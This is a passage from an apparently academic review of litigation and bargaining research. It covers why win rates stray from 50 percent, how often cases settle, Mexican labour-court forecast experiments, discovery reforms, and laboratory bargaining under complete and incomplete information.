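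Actual win rates are often far from half. Siegelman (2019), in *What's Happening in Federal Court?*, reports that plaintiffs won 70 percent of the civil cases that American federal courts decided in 1985. The rate fell almost continuously to 30 percent in 1995 and stayed around that level for the next two decades. A researcher who looked midway through the decline would have found a rate near 50 percent and might have taken it as confirmation of the model. Mark Ramseyer and Minoru Nakazato found that plaintiffs won 80 percent of Japanese lawsuits over fatal car accidents.

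### Why win rates are hard to interpret

Klerman and Lee explain why a win rate of 30 or 80 percent does not refute the model. The 50 percent prediction holds only as forecasting errors approach zero, and the errors are larger than that in every trial researchers can study. A weaker version predicts that the win rate is closer to 50 percent than it would be if every dispute were tried. To test it, researchers need to know how the settled cases would have ended, but those cases have no verdict.

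Both versions also assume that the two sides have the same amount at stake. Researchers can rarely check this, so they usually guess from the type of case. For example, they may assume that a doctor accused of malpractice has a reputation to lose as well as money.

Win rates can still reflect the strength of the claims people file. Siegelman and John Donohue studied employment discrimination cases and expected people to bring weaker claims in recessions, when other jobs are harder to find. Plaintiffs did win a smaller share of trials in recessions. If only evenly balanced cases reached trial, the extra weak claims would have settled and the win rate would have stayed the same.

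### How many cases settle

The 50 percent prediction would be easier to test if nearly all cases settled, because courts would then be close to the limit. The common belief that 95 percent of American cases settle may come from Laurence Ross's 1962 study of car insurance claims, in which only 4 percent went to trial. But another 32 percent ended with no trial and no payment, so only 64 percent settled.

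Theodore Eisenberg and Charlotte Lanvers later estimated from court dockets that 58 percent of cases settled in one federal district and 72 percent in another. Judges decided about 13 percent of the cases without a trial, for instance by dismissing a claim that had no legal basis. Helland, Klerman and colleagues (2017) argue in *Contingent Fee Litigation in New York City* that even these settlement rates are probably too high, because Eisenberg and Lanvers counted most voluntary withdrawals as settlements, and some of those plaintiffs had probably just given up. Klerman and Lee estimate that the settlement rate in the United States is about two-thirds. In other countries it is often 20 percent or lower.

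Some kinds of American case do settle much more often. Lawyers in New York City who work for a share of the payment must file a statement showing how each case ended and what the client received. Helland and colleagues analysed nearly 293,000 of these statements from 2004 to 2013:

| Cases | Settled | Abandoned | Decided by a court |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ross, all claims | 64% | 32% | 4% |
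| Ross, lawsuits only | 51% | 24% | 25% |
| New York, all claims | 84% | 13% | 1% |
| New York, lawsuits only | 91% | 6% | 2% |

Much depends on how researchers treat abandoned claims. If they leave them out, New York's overall settlement rate rises to 98.5 percent.

### Strong claims settle more often

Settled cases have no verdicts, so in 2007 David Studdert and Michelle Mello asked experts to read the files of medical malpractice claims and decide whether the treatment had involved an error. Klerman and Lee consider this perhaps the best test of whether tried cases differ from settled ones. Ten percent of the claims that involved an error went to trial, compared with 23 percent of the others. If the two kinds of claim were equally common, only 30 percent of trials would involve an error.

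The screening model predicts this pattern if doctors know better than patients whether they made a mistake. But doctors' fear for their reputations could also produce it, even if patients knew just as much. The comparison shows that tried cases are a biased sample, but it doesn't identify the cause of the bias.

Medieval English courts recorded verdicts even for some settled cases. Victims or their relatives prosecuted much of the crime themselves, and many accepted a payment to stop. From 1239, judges often sent the accused to a jury anyway. The jurors were local men who already knew about the dispute or had looked into it, so they could reach a verdict without the prosecutor's help. In a 1247 case, Ivo Quarel had hit a man on the head with a hatchet, dragged him home and framed him as a thief. The two settled, but the jury convicted Quarel, who had to promise the king forty marks, or about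 $40,000 in 2011 money.

Klerman, in *The Selection of Thirteenth-Century Disputes for Litigation*, compared 60 settled cases with 123 that went to trial without a settlement. Juries found the defendant guilty as charged in 82 percent of the settled cases and 37 percent of the others. They found about 10 percent of defendants innocent in the settled cases and about a third in the others, and convicted the rest of something less serious. (Klerman and Lee's 2025 review reverses the figures of 82 and 37 percent, but the tables in the original paper are clear.)

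More than half of the known settlements have no recorded verdict, and in another 100 cases the records do not show whether the prosecutor settled or gave up. Klerman thinks the missing cases are unlikely to explain such a large difference. Jurors may also have treated a settlement as a sign of guilt.

Klerman concludes that the results fit both theories. Defendants probably knew better than their accusers whether they were guilty. They also had more at stake, because a convicted defendant usually paid a large fine to the king, while a successful prosecutor received no money.

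Excluding cases that prosecutors dropped, two-thirds of those with known outcomes went to trial, far more than the Priest–Klein model predicts if a trial costs more than a settlement. Klerman suggests that settling may have cost more than going to trial, since few people had lawyers and courts could fine them for settling. If so, some of these trials were not bargaining breakdowns, because no settlement would have left both sides better off.

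### Almost no difference in New York

In the New York statements, plaintiffs received an average of $89,168 when they settled and $92,534 when a court decided the case, counting defeats as zero. They won 29 percent of the decided cases and averaged $315,187 when they won. If defendants usually knew more, they should have settled the strong claims and fought the weak ones, making the average settlement larger than the average judgment. Helland, Klerman and Lee (2018) suggest in *Maybe there Is No Bias in the Selection of Disputes for Litigation* that selection may be small or nonexistent.

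Claims that go to trial can look like all the others even when trials result from divergent estimates. In one model, the two sides disagree about the size of the damages. Suppose each side's estimate can be wrong by up to 50 percent, whatever the true amount, and trial costs also rise in proportion to the claim. Claims for $10,000 and $1 million are then equally likely to go to trial. Finding no difference between tried and settled claims therefore does not mean that the two sides forecast well.

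The two averages may also be less alike than they look, because a few huge payments have a large effect on them. A rough calculation from the spread of payments gives a margin of error of about $21,000 either way for the difference, so the true averages could differ by a fifth.

The averages could also be similar because different kinds of selection cancel out. Defendants may know more in some cases and plaintiffs in others, or large claims may settle more often while defendants' stronger bargaining position keeps the average settlement down. Helland and colleagues find that versions of the screening, signalling and Priest–Klein models can all reproduce the New York figures, so none of the three can be ruled out.

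### Private information or divergent estimates?

Joel Waldfogel looked at how win rates change as trials become rarer. Suppose defendants know their own chance of losing, and every chance from 0 to 100 percent is equally common. If the half with the strongest defences go to trial, plaintiffs win 25 percent of trials. If only the strongest tenth do, plaintiffs win 5 percent. So when one side has private information, plaintiffs' win rates should move towards 0 or 100 percent as trials become rarer, depending on which side knows more. In the Priest–Klein model, by contrast, they should move towards 50 percent.

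*The Selection Hypothesis and the Relationship between Trial and Plaintiff Victory* (Waldfogel, 1993) compared trial rates and win rates across judges and types of case in American federal courts. Where only about one case in ten went to trial, plaintiffs won close to half the trials. Where trials were common, win rates varied widely, and some were close to 0 or 100 percent. This pattern supports the Priest–Klein model.

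Private information may matter more at the start of a lawsuit. Waldfogel (1998), in *Reconciling Asymmetric Information and Divergent Expectations Theories of Litigation*, found lopsided win rates in cases that judges decided before trial, as private information would predict, but more balanced rates at trial. Waldfogel attributes the difference to early rulings and settlements, which remove the claims that plaintiffs would probably win as well as those they would probably lose. American litigants must also share much of their evidence before trial, so much of the private information may be gone by then. Trials might show more signs of private information in a country without this requirement.

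*Does the Priest and Klein Model Travel?* (Chang and Hubbard, 2018) examines about 477,000 civil cases in Taiwan, 24 percent of which settled. It groups the cases by court, procedure and subject, and compares the groups' settlement rates with their win rates. Outside debt collection, a settlement rate 10 percentage points higher went with a win rate only about 1 point closer to 50 percent. Among cases worth more than $75,000, there was no clear relation. Chang and Hubbard would expect win rates to move away from 50 percent if one side had private information, but they did not find this. The published version, *New Empirical Tests for Classic Litigation Selection Models* (Chang and Hubbard, 2021), describes the support for the 50 percent prediction as weak at best.

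Chang and Hubbard also compared contract cases with tort cases (accidents and other wrongs). Defendants in accident cases are more likely to know something the plaintiff does not, such as how careful the defendant was. Win rates were further from 50 percent in tort cases, as the private-information theory predicts. But this result reversed when they counted a partial victory as half a win, and they call it inconclusive, or perhaps some support for the prediction.

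They found much stronger evidence that larger claims settle less often. Most Taiwanese lawyers charge a flat fee, so under the same procedure a trial costs about the same whatever the size of the claim. When the claim is large, even a small disagreement about the plaintiff's chances can outweigh the savings from settling. In the 2018 version, doubling the amount at stake lowered the settlement rate by about 1 percentage point. Leandra Lederman likewise found that American tax cases with higher stakes were more likely to go to trial. But Bebchuk's model predicts the same effect. Larger damages widen the gap between the awards that a plaintiff thinks possible, while trial costs stay the same, so the plaintiff has more reason to risk a high demand. The effect of stakes therefore does not favour either theory.

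In 1996, Daniel Kessler, Thomas Meites and Geoffrey Miller used data from many types of case to test several explanations at once for why plaintiffs' win rates differ from 50 percent. Klerman and Lee report that plaintiffs won 3.8 percent less often when defendants had more at stake, but that this result was only borderline significant. Most of the other factors in the 1996 study helped explain the differences, including private information, disputes over damages instead of liability, and conflicts of interest between lawyers and clients. This suggests that trials have several causes, and that their mix varies between types of case.

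Some trials may have little to do with either theory. Eisenberg and Farber (1997), in *The Litigious Plaintiff Hypothesis*, assume that some people find litigation much less burdensome than others do, and that individuals vary more in this than companies do. People who don't mind going to court will sue even when their claims are weak. Cases brought by individuals should then go to trial more often than cases brought by companies, and the plaintiffs should win less often. Data on more than 200,000 federal cases generally fit this prediction. Plaintiffs who don't mind a trial have less reason to settle, so learning more about the other side may not change their decision.

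Gelbach argues that researchers may be unable to use win rates and trial rates to tell the theories apart, because a general version of the Priest–Klein model can fit nearly any combination of these rates. Chang and Hubbard reply that a test is still useful if researchers commit to reasonable assumptions beforehand. They assume, for example, that cases range from near-certain wins for the plaintiff to near-certain losses. Waldfogel's test also depends on this assumption, because if every plaintiff had at least a 40 percent chance of winning, the win rate could not approach zero, however much defendants knew.

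### Would better information mean fewer trials?

These studies mostly examine which cases go to trial, not whether better information would reduce the number of trials. The win rate can move closer to 50 percent without any drop in that number. In the earlier example of Bebchuk's model, moving the defendant's two possible chances of losing from 70 and 30 percent to 62 and 38 percent raises the plaintiffs' win rate at trial from 30 to 38 percent but prevents no trials.

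Waldfogel's 1993 study estimates how large litigants' forecasting errors typically were. The errors appeared to be larger in tort cases than in disputes over contracts or property. Waldfogel did not observe anyone's forecasts, but calculated how large the errors would have to be for the Priest–Klein model to produce the actual trial rates and win rates. Because the model already assumes that larger errors cause more trials, the estimates are not evidence that they do.

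Comparisons between countries are not much better evidence. American litigants share more evidence than Taiwanese litigants and settle far more often, as we would expect if information prevented trials. But going to court is also cheaper in Taiwan, and only about a quarter of plaintiffs there have a lawyer. Debt collection makes up a large share of Taiwanese cases, and about 70 percent of lawsuits over borrowed money end in a default judgment, which a court can issue when one side does not appear. Many of these borrowers may owe the money and have no defence, so more information would probably not have led the two sides to settle.

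## What happens when real disputants are given information

Researchers who study court records can only infer whether better information would have prevented a trial, because they cannot change what the parties knew. In *Information and bargaining through agents*, Sadka, Seira and Woodruff (2024) ran experiments in Mexico's largest labour court, giving randomly chosen parties in live cases a statistical forecast of how their case would end. They report that the forecasts nearly doubled settlement rates.

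Almost all of the court's cases come from dismissed workers who say their employer has not paid the severance the law requires, which is 90 days' wages and often more. The court receives more than 35,000 cases a year and finishes fewer than 30,000. About 55 percent settle, usually within a year, while judgments rarely take less than three years. Even workers who win may collect little, because firms can move their assets or declare bankruptcy. Sadka and colleagues examined past cases for a working paper, last revised in 2020, and found that more than half of the workers who won collected nothing.

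### A forecast for each case

The forecasts came from models based on the court's records of finished cases, about 2,200 at first and later 5,005. The models used facts from the worker's initial filing, such as wage, hours, years at the firm, type of lawyer and the payments claimed. Sadka and colleagues fitted them to 70 percent of the cases and chose the versions that best predicted the rest.

One sheet, for a worker who had earned 350 pesos a day, listed a legal minimum of about 44,100 pesos if the worker won. The model predicted a 65 percent chance of a settlement, worth about 26,100 pesos on average, a 3 percent chance of winning and collecting about 50,900, and a 31 percent chance of ending with nothing. These figures imply that similar workers who did not settle received about 5,000 pesos on average.

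That last figure is less reliable than the settlement figure because the models used only finished cases. Of the older cases, 29 percent were still open, and most of those were probably heading for a judgment or abandonment. The researchers warned the parties about this and spent about five minutes explaining each sheet.

The first experiment, in 2016, covered 636 cases at any stage in one division of the court. The researchers randomly assigned 315 of these to receive a forecast, and both sides saw the same sheet. The second experiment covered 1,096 cases at their first hearing in five divisions. This time the researchers randomised by day, and 768 cases fell on days when they provided forecasts.

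Each side now received its own sheet. Both sheets gave the expected settlement. The worker's sheet also showed how often workers who went to judgment collected nothing, and the firm's showed how much workers collected when they won. Each side therefore saw its main risk in refusing to settle, which made the sheets partly an argument for settling.

The third experiment involved 1,929 dismissed workers who had come to the court for advice and had not yet hired a lawyer or sued. On randomly chosen days, 925 of them received a forecast, and their employers did not.

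| Group | Settled without a forecast | Settled with a forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cases at any stage, same day | 6% | 11% |
| The same, worker at the hearing | 19% | 35% |
| First hearings, same day | 16% | 20% |
| The same, worker at the hearing | 27% | 42% |
| Workers who had not sued, within two months | 39% | 45% |

(The right-hand column adds the estimated effect to the rate without a forecast.)

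In the first experiment, the settlement rate nearly doubled when disputants were given a forecast. At first hearings, it rose by about a quarter, an increase that chance could explain. The result is clearest when the two experiments are combined. A forecast raised the same-day settlement rate from 23 to 38 percent when the worker attended, but made almost no difference when only the lawyers did, as in most hearings.

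Sadka and colleagues later tested whether the researchers' presence alone encouraged people to settle, by handing out a leaflet about the court's conciliators, officials who help the two sides negotiate. The leaflet had no effect on settlement. The parties also did not simply adopt the forecast amount. Only 29 percent of settlements after a forecast were within 25 percent of the forecast amount, compared with 24 percent of settlements in the control group.

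### Three and a half years later

A forecast might only have brought forward settlements that would have happened anyway. After 42 months, when almost 90 percent of the cases had ended, about 50 percent of the control cases in which the worker had attended had settled, compared with an estimated 58 percent of similar cases with a forecast. The 9-point gap is smaller than the 15-point gap on the day, and chance could explain it. For workers with private lawyers, the gap at 42 months was 15 points, which is stronger evidence of a lasting effect but still not conclusive.

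Across all cases, whether or not the worker was present, 48 percent of those with a forecast had settled, compared with 41 percent of those without one. Workers had lost at judgment in 20 percent of cases with a forecast and 27 percent of the others. Sadka and colleagues conclude that the extra settlements came mainly from cases the workers would have lost.

This comparison probably exaggerates the effect, because first-hearing cases, which settle more readily, made up about 70 percent of the group with forecasts but only half of the other group. Estimates that adjust for differences between the court's divisions show a gain when workers attended and a slight loss when they did not. Since workers attended only 18 percent of hearings, the two roughly cancel out, leaving almost no lasting change across all cases.

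Cases with private lawyers ended almost four months sooner when the worker had seen the forecast, though this estimate is also uncertain. The average value of payouts did not clearly change, but workers who saw the forecast did better on a measure that gives more weight to the difference between nothing and a small payment. The forecasts seem to have helped some workers get a modest settlement instead of nothing, but may have led a few others to give up a large award.

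In the experiment with workers who had not yet sued, those given a forecast were about 7 percentage points less likely to report two months later that they had stopped paying a basic bill such as electricity or rent. They were also about 7 points less likely to have lacked money for food. The court then proposed changing federal labour law to include personalised forecasts and conciliation before filing, and the Mexican Senate passed the proposals in 2019.

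### What the forecast changed

The published paper describes these results as the first experimental evidence from live court cases that reducing information asymmetries reduces delay. But the forecast did not reveal the kind of private information that Bebchuk's model depends on. Many Mexican firms make new employees sign an undated letter of resignation, which the firm can date and produce if the worker later sues. The forecasting models had no access to such letters, to a firm's hidden assets, or to anything else that only the firm knew about its case.

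The private-information view could still explain the results if firms' lawyers knew how such cases usually end and workers did not. A firm's lawyer who tells a worker to expect nothing has a reason to lie, while the court's statistics come from a more neutral source. The surveys only weakly support this explanation, because firms' lawyers were not reliably well informed. At first hearings, they put their own side's chance of winning at 40 percent on average, compared with 67 percent in the models' predictions.

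Divergent estimates fit the surveys better. In the first experiment, workers put their chance of winning at 79 percent, while firms' lawyers put the firm's chance at 68 percent, which implies a 32 percent chance for the worker. That 47-point gap is well above the threshold of one third that Priest and Klein used for a trial. The gap at first hearings was 20 points. Workers also expected awards more than twice as large as firms did.

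Workers who had not yet sued began with an average forecast of 89 percent, and reading the sheet lowered it by only 6 points. But just 30 percent of them lowered their forecasts, so if the others did not change theirs, that 30 percent must have lowered theirs by an average of about 20 points. A drop that large could open a settlement range in some disputes, and the settlement rate rose by about 6 points. The employers in this experiment saw no forecast, so the change must have started with the workers.

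Some of this optimism came from ignorance. Only 27 percent of the workers surveyed in the first experiment knew that the law entitled them to 90 days' pay, and between 20 and 50 percent answered wrongly when asked whether their own lawsuit included a particular claim. Forecasts can correct such ignorance but are less likely to remove the self-serving bias that Babcock and Loewenstein found among students who had read the same case file. Most of the Mexican workers stayed very optimistic after reading the sheet.

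### Lawyers between the forecast and the client

The lawyers' role is harder to fit into either theory. When a worker was absent, both sides' lawyers could still see the forecast. If disagreement between the lawyers had been the main obstacle, settlements should have risen, either immediately or over the following years. They did not, which suggests that the lawyers either did not pass the forecast on to their clients or could not persuade them with it.

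Private lawyers have reasons to keep a case going. They typically charge about 2,000 pesos to file it and take 30 percent of whatever the worker recovers. This share seems to give lawyer and client the same goal, but they value time and risk differently. The median worker in the survey discounted the future at 50 percent a year. Suppose a firm offers 20,000 pesos now, and a judgment in two years would bring 40,000 on average:

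- The worker's share of the offer is 14,000. The worker's share of the judgment is 28,000, which is worth only about 12,400 today at 50 percent a year.
- The lawyer's share of the offer is 6,000. The lawyer's share of the judgment is 12,000, worth about 9,900 today if the lawyer discounts at 10 percent a year.

The worker would gain by settling, but the lawyer would gain by waiting. The worker also has more reason to settle to avoid the risk of losing, because each worker had only one case, while the median lawyer in the survey had more than 30 under way and could withstand losing some.

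Workers also can't easily tell a good lawyer from a bad one. More than four-fifths were using the court for the first time, and 38 percent had found their lawyer on the pavement outside the court. In comparable cases, private lawyers claimed 86 percent more than the free public lawyers but recovered no more, and their clients had to pay them.

Some doubts remain about this explanation. Workers chose whether to attend, so those who came may have been more open to settling. Sadka and colleagues tested this using hearing times, which the court assigned at random and which affected attendance. The result hardly changed. Lawyers might also have failed to explain the forecast without meaning to hide it. When surveyed in the first experiment, they were as optimistic as their clients, so some may have distrusted the statistics.

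Only 132 cases involved public lawyers, too few to show whether the forecast worked differently in those cases. Varying the type of lawyer would test this more directly. EDI, the research programme that helped fund the project, says in *Improving the Effectiveness of Labor Courts through Information and Conciliation* that the project includes incentives for workers to consult a public lawyer before suing.

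Lawyers can also make agreement easier. Ronald Gilson and Robert Mnookin argued in 1994 that lawyers who face each other repeatedly may cooperate where their clients, who meet once, would not. However, *How Legal Representation Affects Case Outcomes* (Huang, 2008) found that in more than 100,000 Taiwanese civil cases, settlement was least likely when both sides had lawyers. People may hire lawyers for the disputes that are hardest to settle, so this does not show that the lawyers made settlement less likely.

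If lawyers were the obstacle to settlement in Mexico, the breakdowns there resemble the strikes in Ashenfelter and Johnson's model, in which union leaders know what the firm will pay but the members do not. The missing information then has to reach the person who bears the losses from the dispute, and telling the negotiators more may change nothing.

### Rules that force disclosure

The Mexican forecasts did not reveal each firm's private information. Discovery, the American procedure for exchanging evidence before trial, is meant to bring out such information. A litigant can demand documents, send the other side written questions and question witnesses under oath. *The Economics of Civil Procedure* (Klerman, 2015) reviews decades of theory on whether discovery leads to more settlements and finds that the answer depends on the assumptions.

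In the early 1970s, Richard Posner argued that discovery usually helps disputants settle, because seeing the same evidence should make their forecasts more similar. Robert Cooter and Daniel Rubinfeld showed in 1994 that it can also make settlement harder. Suppose damages are 100 and a trial costs each side 10. The defendant has a damaging document and puts the plaintiff's chance of winning at 70 percent, while the plaintiff, who has not seen it, puts it at 50. The plaintiff would accept 40 or more and the defendant would pay up to 80, so they can settle. If the plaintiff then reads the document and becomes 95 percent confident, the plaintiff will want at least 85, which is more than the defendant will pay.

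Joel Schrag described another way discovery can discourage settlement. If every negligent defendant accepted an early offer, the plaintiff would assume that anyone who refused was innocent and would not investigate them closely. Some negligent defendants therefore refuse too, hoping to pass as innocent.

Taiwan introduced a limited form of discovery in 2000. *Does Discovery Promote Settlement?* (Huang 2009) studied more than 175,000 civil cases that ended between 1996 and 2006 and concluded that discovery promoted settlement. According to Klerman, settlement rates fell by about 7 percent in the four years before the reform and rose by about 3 percent in the six years after it.

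The timing suggests that the reform helped settlements recover, but it applied to the whole country, so there is no unreformed group to compare with. Nobody has explained the earlier fall, and if its cause went away around 2000, settlements could have recovered without the reform. Taiwan's rules mainly required litigants to share the evidence they planned to use, and gave a plaintiff little power to uncover a document that the defendant wanted to hide. If the reform worked, it probably did so by preventing surprises at trial.

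American evidence on early disclosure is less encouraging. In 1998, the RAND Institute for Civil Justice found that requiring litigants to share key information without waiting for a request did not reduce delays or lawyers' hours.

In a later pilot project, about 75 federal judges told both sides in employment discrimination cases to exchange a standard set of information within 30 days of the employer's first response. In early results published in Judicature (2016), 51 percent of 477 pilot cases settled, compared with 30 percent of 672 other cases. A larger study, *Initial Discovery Protocols for Employment Cases Alleging Adverse Action* (Cantone and Lee, 2018), found almost no difference, with settlement rates of 48 percent for 869 pilot cases and 45 percent for 873 others.

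The settlement rate of the pilot cases hardly changed between the two studies, but the rate in the comparison group rose from 30 to 45 percent, so most of the early success depended on which cases the researchers chose for comparison. Neither study was a randomised experiment. Judges volunteered for the pilot, and 64 percent of the pilot cases that Cantone and Lee identified came from Connecticut.

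Pilot cases also took longer, with a median of 11.5 months compared with 10.2 for the others. Outside Connecticut, the gap in medians was less than half a month, which could be chance. Pilot cases had fewer disputes about discovery, with at least one side asking the judge to intervene in 22 percent of them, compared with 31 percent of the others. This was partly because judges in Connecticut usually issued a standard confidentiality order without waiting for a request.

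Discovery is also expensive. In a 1997 survey of American lawyers, it accounted for about half of the cost of litigation. *An empirical study of the economics of pretrial discovery* (Shepherd, 1999) examined how one side's requests affect the other's. According to a summary on Law Department Management Blog, *Law departments initiate more discovery as plaintiffs do*, the study used a survey of lawyers in 369 federal cases and found that defendants responded to heavier discovery by plaintiffs with more of their own, while plaintiffs did not increase theirs in response to defendants.

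These costs matter because settlement is only a means of reducing waste. Suppose discovery costs each side 2 in every case, and each trial it prevents saves the two sides 20 together. It would have to prevent a trial in one case out of five to pay for itself, and far fewer American cases than that reach trial. Klerman concludes that discovery almost certainly raises the total cost of litigation even if it increases settlement. Its main benefit would then have to be more accurate outcomes, which give people a stronger reason to obey the law.

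### Opening a firm's books

The equivalent for strikes would be a rule requiring employers to show unions their accounts. Card's model of strikes suggests why employers might resist it. In the earlier example, where the union does not know what a worker's output is worth to the firm, on average strikes waste about 2.9 per worker and firms earn a profit of about 9.

If the union could see each firm's true figure, it would demand exactly that amount, which every firm could afford. There would be no strikes, but firms would earn nothing. Workers' average income would rise by about 12, with only 2.9 coming from avoided strikes and the rest from firms' profits. Real unions cannot take everything, since firms make offers too. But the example shows how disclosure can prevent breakdowns and still raise demands, so the side with private information may prefer an occasional strike to disclosure.

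## Laboratory bargaining with complete and incomplete information

In a laboratory, experimenters decide what each bargainer knows. They can show the amount of money at stake to both people or to only one, and then count how often each kind of pair fails to agree. If private information causes most breakdowns, pairs who both know everything that matters to the bargain should almost always agree.

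### Two fair ways to divide the same tickets

A clean test needs bargainers who know what every agreement is worth to both of them. Telling them the amounts of money is not enough, because people differ in how much they dislike risk. Roth and Malouf (1982), in *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining*, describe how they avoided this problem in an experiment three years earlier. Two players divided 100 lottery tickets, each giving its holder a 1 percent chance of winning a cash prize. If they did not agree in time, both got nothing. Because a player could only win the prize or not win it, standard theory measures an agreement's value to each player by their number of tickets alone. Players therefore had complete information in the theory's sense even if they did not know the size of each other's prizes.

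In one game, the prizes were $1.25 and $3.75. In eight pairs, each player knew only their own prize, and the pairs divided the tickets almost equally. In eleven other pairs, both players knew both prizes, and the player with the smaller prize received an average of about 35 tickets more than the other. Besides an equal division of tickets, which gives equal chances of winning, knowing both prizes had given these players a second idea of a fair split, in which 75 tickets for the smaller prize and 25 for the larger give equal expected winnings of about 94 cents. The average agreement was between these two splits.

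Only some facts about the other side have this effect. In a 1981 experiment, Roth, Malouf and Keith Murnighan stated the prizes in chips that had a cash value. Roth and Schoumaker's *Expectations and Reputations in Bargaining* (1982) reports that players who knew how many chips their opponent could win, but not what the chips were worth, still divided the tickets about equally. The split changed only when both players knew the cash values.

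Roth and Murnighan (1982), in *The Role of Information in Bargaining*, then varied which player knew both prizes. One player could win $20 and the other $5, so the rival fair splits were 50 tickets each, or 80 for the $5 player and 20 for the $20 player, which gives both expected winnings of $4. In half of the pairs, it was *common knowledge* who had seen what: both players knew it, knew that the other knew it, and so on. In the other half, players learned only that their opponent might or might not know their prize. The Stanford lecture slides *Nash Bargaining* give the share of games that ended without agreement:

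| Who knew both prizes | Common knowledge | Not common knowledge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither player | 14% | 8% |
| Only the $20 player | 20% | 17% |
| Only the $5 player | 19% | 33% |
| Both players | 17% | 26% |

Standard theory predicts no disagreements in any of these conditions. The disagreement rate was lowest among the players who knew least. When it was not common knowledge who knew what, telling both players both prizes raised the rate from 8 to 26 percent, but doing so made little difference when it was common knowledge.

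How players divided the tickets depended mainly on whether the $5 player knew both prizes, since only that player gains by comparing them. Bargaining failed most often, 33 percent of the time, when the $5 player knew both prizes and the $20 player did not know this. This was probably because the $5 player asked for far more than half of the tickets and the $20 player could not tell whether the explanation for the request was true. The failure rate fell to 19 percent when both knew that the $5 player had seen both prizes.

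Roth and Schoumaker conclude that disagreements are more frequent without common knowledge. The table supports this only where the $5 player knew both prizes. In the other two rows, disagreements were slightly less frequent without common knowledge.

Camerer, Nave and Smith (2019), in *Dynamic Unstructured Bargaining with Private Information*, review this series of experiments and trace many of the disagreements to self-serving differences over which split to adopt. The players agreed on the facts but disagreed about whether fairness meant equal tickets or equal money, and each tended to prefer the version that paid them more. Thompson and Loewenstein found the same kind of bias in their laboratory strikes.

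Roth and Schoumaker tested whether experience could settle such a disagreement. Their players had prizes of $40 or $10. They played 25 games, the first 15 against a computer program, but believed that all their opponents were people. In one group, the program led both kinds of player to expect the split with equal winnings, 20 tickets for the $40 player and 80 for the $10 player. In another group, it led them to expect 50 tickets each. When players later bargained with one another and could see each other's recent results, those with different expectations obtained different payoffs. Everyone knew the prizes, which were the same in both groups, so the prizes alone could not have determined the split. The outcome in Fernandez and Glazer's model of strikes also depends on which pattern the two sides expect.

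### When only one side knows the sum

The strike models concern a different kind of ignorance, in which the union does not know how much there is to divide. *An Experimental Analysis of Strikes in Bargaining Games with One-Sided Private Information* (Forsythe, Kennan and Sopher, 1991) reproduced this in the laboratory. One player knew the sum, and the other knew only how likely each possible sum was. The two could exchange messages freely.

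The theory behind the experiment predicts when disagreements can be useful. Suppose the sum is either 30 or 100. As with the defendant's secret memo, players who always agree must settle on the same payment in both cases. To get more when the sum is 100, the uninformed player must sometimes refuse a small payment, so that the informed player is less tempted to bluff that the sum is 30.

Suppose half of the negotiations over 30 fail, and the other half end in an equal split of 15 each. An informed player with 100 could pretend to have 30, and would keep 85 half of the time, or 42.5 on average. That player will therefore pay up to 57.5 for a certain agreement. The alternative is a fixed payment of 22.5 that both kinds of informed player always accept:

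| | Half of negotiations over 30 fail | Fixed payment, no failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Informed player with 30 receives | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Informed player with 100 receives | 42.5 | 77.5 |
| Uninformed player's average, if 100 has a 70% chance | 42.5 | 22.5 |
| Uninformed player's average, if 100 has a 20% chance | 17.5 | 22.5 |

If 100 has only a 20 percent chance, the fixed payment is at least as good for everyone, and the failures are pure waste. If 100 has a 70 percent chance, the uninformed player would lose by giving up the failures. The two arrangements are equally good for the uninformed player when the chance of 100 is 30 percent, which is the smaller sum divided by the larger. The general condition with two possible sums is that disagreement over the smaller one can be efficient only if

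smaller sum / larger sum < probability of the larger sum

"Efficient" here means only that no other arrangement could make someone better off and nobody worse off without giving the informed player a reason to lie. These disagreements are still breakdowns, because the players lose money they could have divided if both had known the sum.

Forsythe and colleagues compared games that met the condition with games that did not, and found the condition very helpful in explaining when strikes occurred. However, according to Tournadre and Villeval, some strikes occurred when the sum was large and the condition did not hold, though strikes were more frequent when the sum was small and the condition held.

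### Six possible sums and ten seconds

Camerer and colleagues extended this to six possible sums, from $1 to $6, all equally likely. They recruited 110 people at two Californian universities, and each played 120 rounds against changing opponents. The players could not talk. Instead, they each moved a marker along a scale to show how much the uninformed player should receive, and they had a deal if both markers stayed at the same point for a second and a half. If they did not agree within ten seconds, both got nothing.

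The theory predicts that disagreements become rarer as the sum grows. If negotiations over $6 failed more often than negotiations over $1, a player with one of those sums would gain by bargaining as if they had the other. One sentence of the paper's abstract reverses the prediction, but the proof is clear.

The theory also implies that players cannot always split the money equally and always agree. An informed player with $6 keeps $3 from an equal split. By pretending to have $5, the player would pay only $2.50 and keep $3.50. To make this unprofitable, negotiations over $5 must fail one time in seven, and negotiations over smaller sums must fail more often still. Players can avoid failures at $4 and above only if the uninformed player receives the same $2 from each of those sums. Camerer and colleagues worked out the failure rates for both patterns:

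| Sum | Actual failures | Predicted if players avoid needless failures | Predicted if players always split equally |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1 | 58% | 60% | 71% |
| $2 | 52% | 40% | 57% |
| $3 | 46% | 20% | 43% |
| $4 | 31% | 0% | 29% |
| $5 | 27% | 0% | 14% |
| $6 | 19% | 0% | 0% |

As predicted, the failure rate fell steadily as the sum grew. The players seem to have mixed the two patterns. When the sum was $5 or $6, the most common payment to the uninformed player was $2, followed by half the sum. But 39 percent of negotiations failed, more than either pattern implies (20 and 36 percent), and the players lost about a third of the money available.

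The falling rate is good evidence that private information matters, but weaker evidence that players reasoned as the theory assumes, because an uninformed player who demanded $2 every time would also fail to reach a deal more often when the sum was small. With the sum held constant, each extra dollar in the uninformed player's first demand lowered the chance of a deal by about 5 percentage points.

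The experiment also had no group in which both players knew the sum, so it cannot show how many of the failures better information would have prevented. The ten-second limit may have caused some of them, since more than half of the deals were made in the last two seconds. Practice raised the chance of a deal by only about 3 percentage points from the first half of the rounds to the second.

### What a second union can learn

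Tournadre and Villeval varied the information in a way that resembles bargaining in an industry. They put 68 students in Lyon into groups of four, each with two unions and two firms. A firm had a 70 percent chance of having 100 to share and otherwise had 30, and only the firm knew which. The union made one demand. If the firm refused, this counted as a strike and both got nothing. A second union then bargained with a second firm, which usually had the same amount to share as the first.

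Some of the second unions learned what the first union had believed, demanded and received, while others learned only what it had received.

| What the second union learned | Strikes in the first negotiation | Strikes in the second negotiation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First union's belief, demand and payoff | 38% | 29% |
| First union's payoff only | 43% | 38% |

Strikes became less common in the second negotiation. They fell more when the second union had more information, but that difference could be due to chance. The fall was also much smaller than predicted for players who care only about money, whose strike rate should have dropped from 30 percent to about 4 percent.

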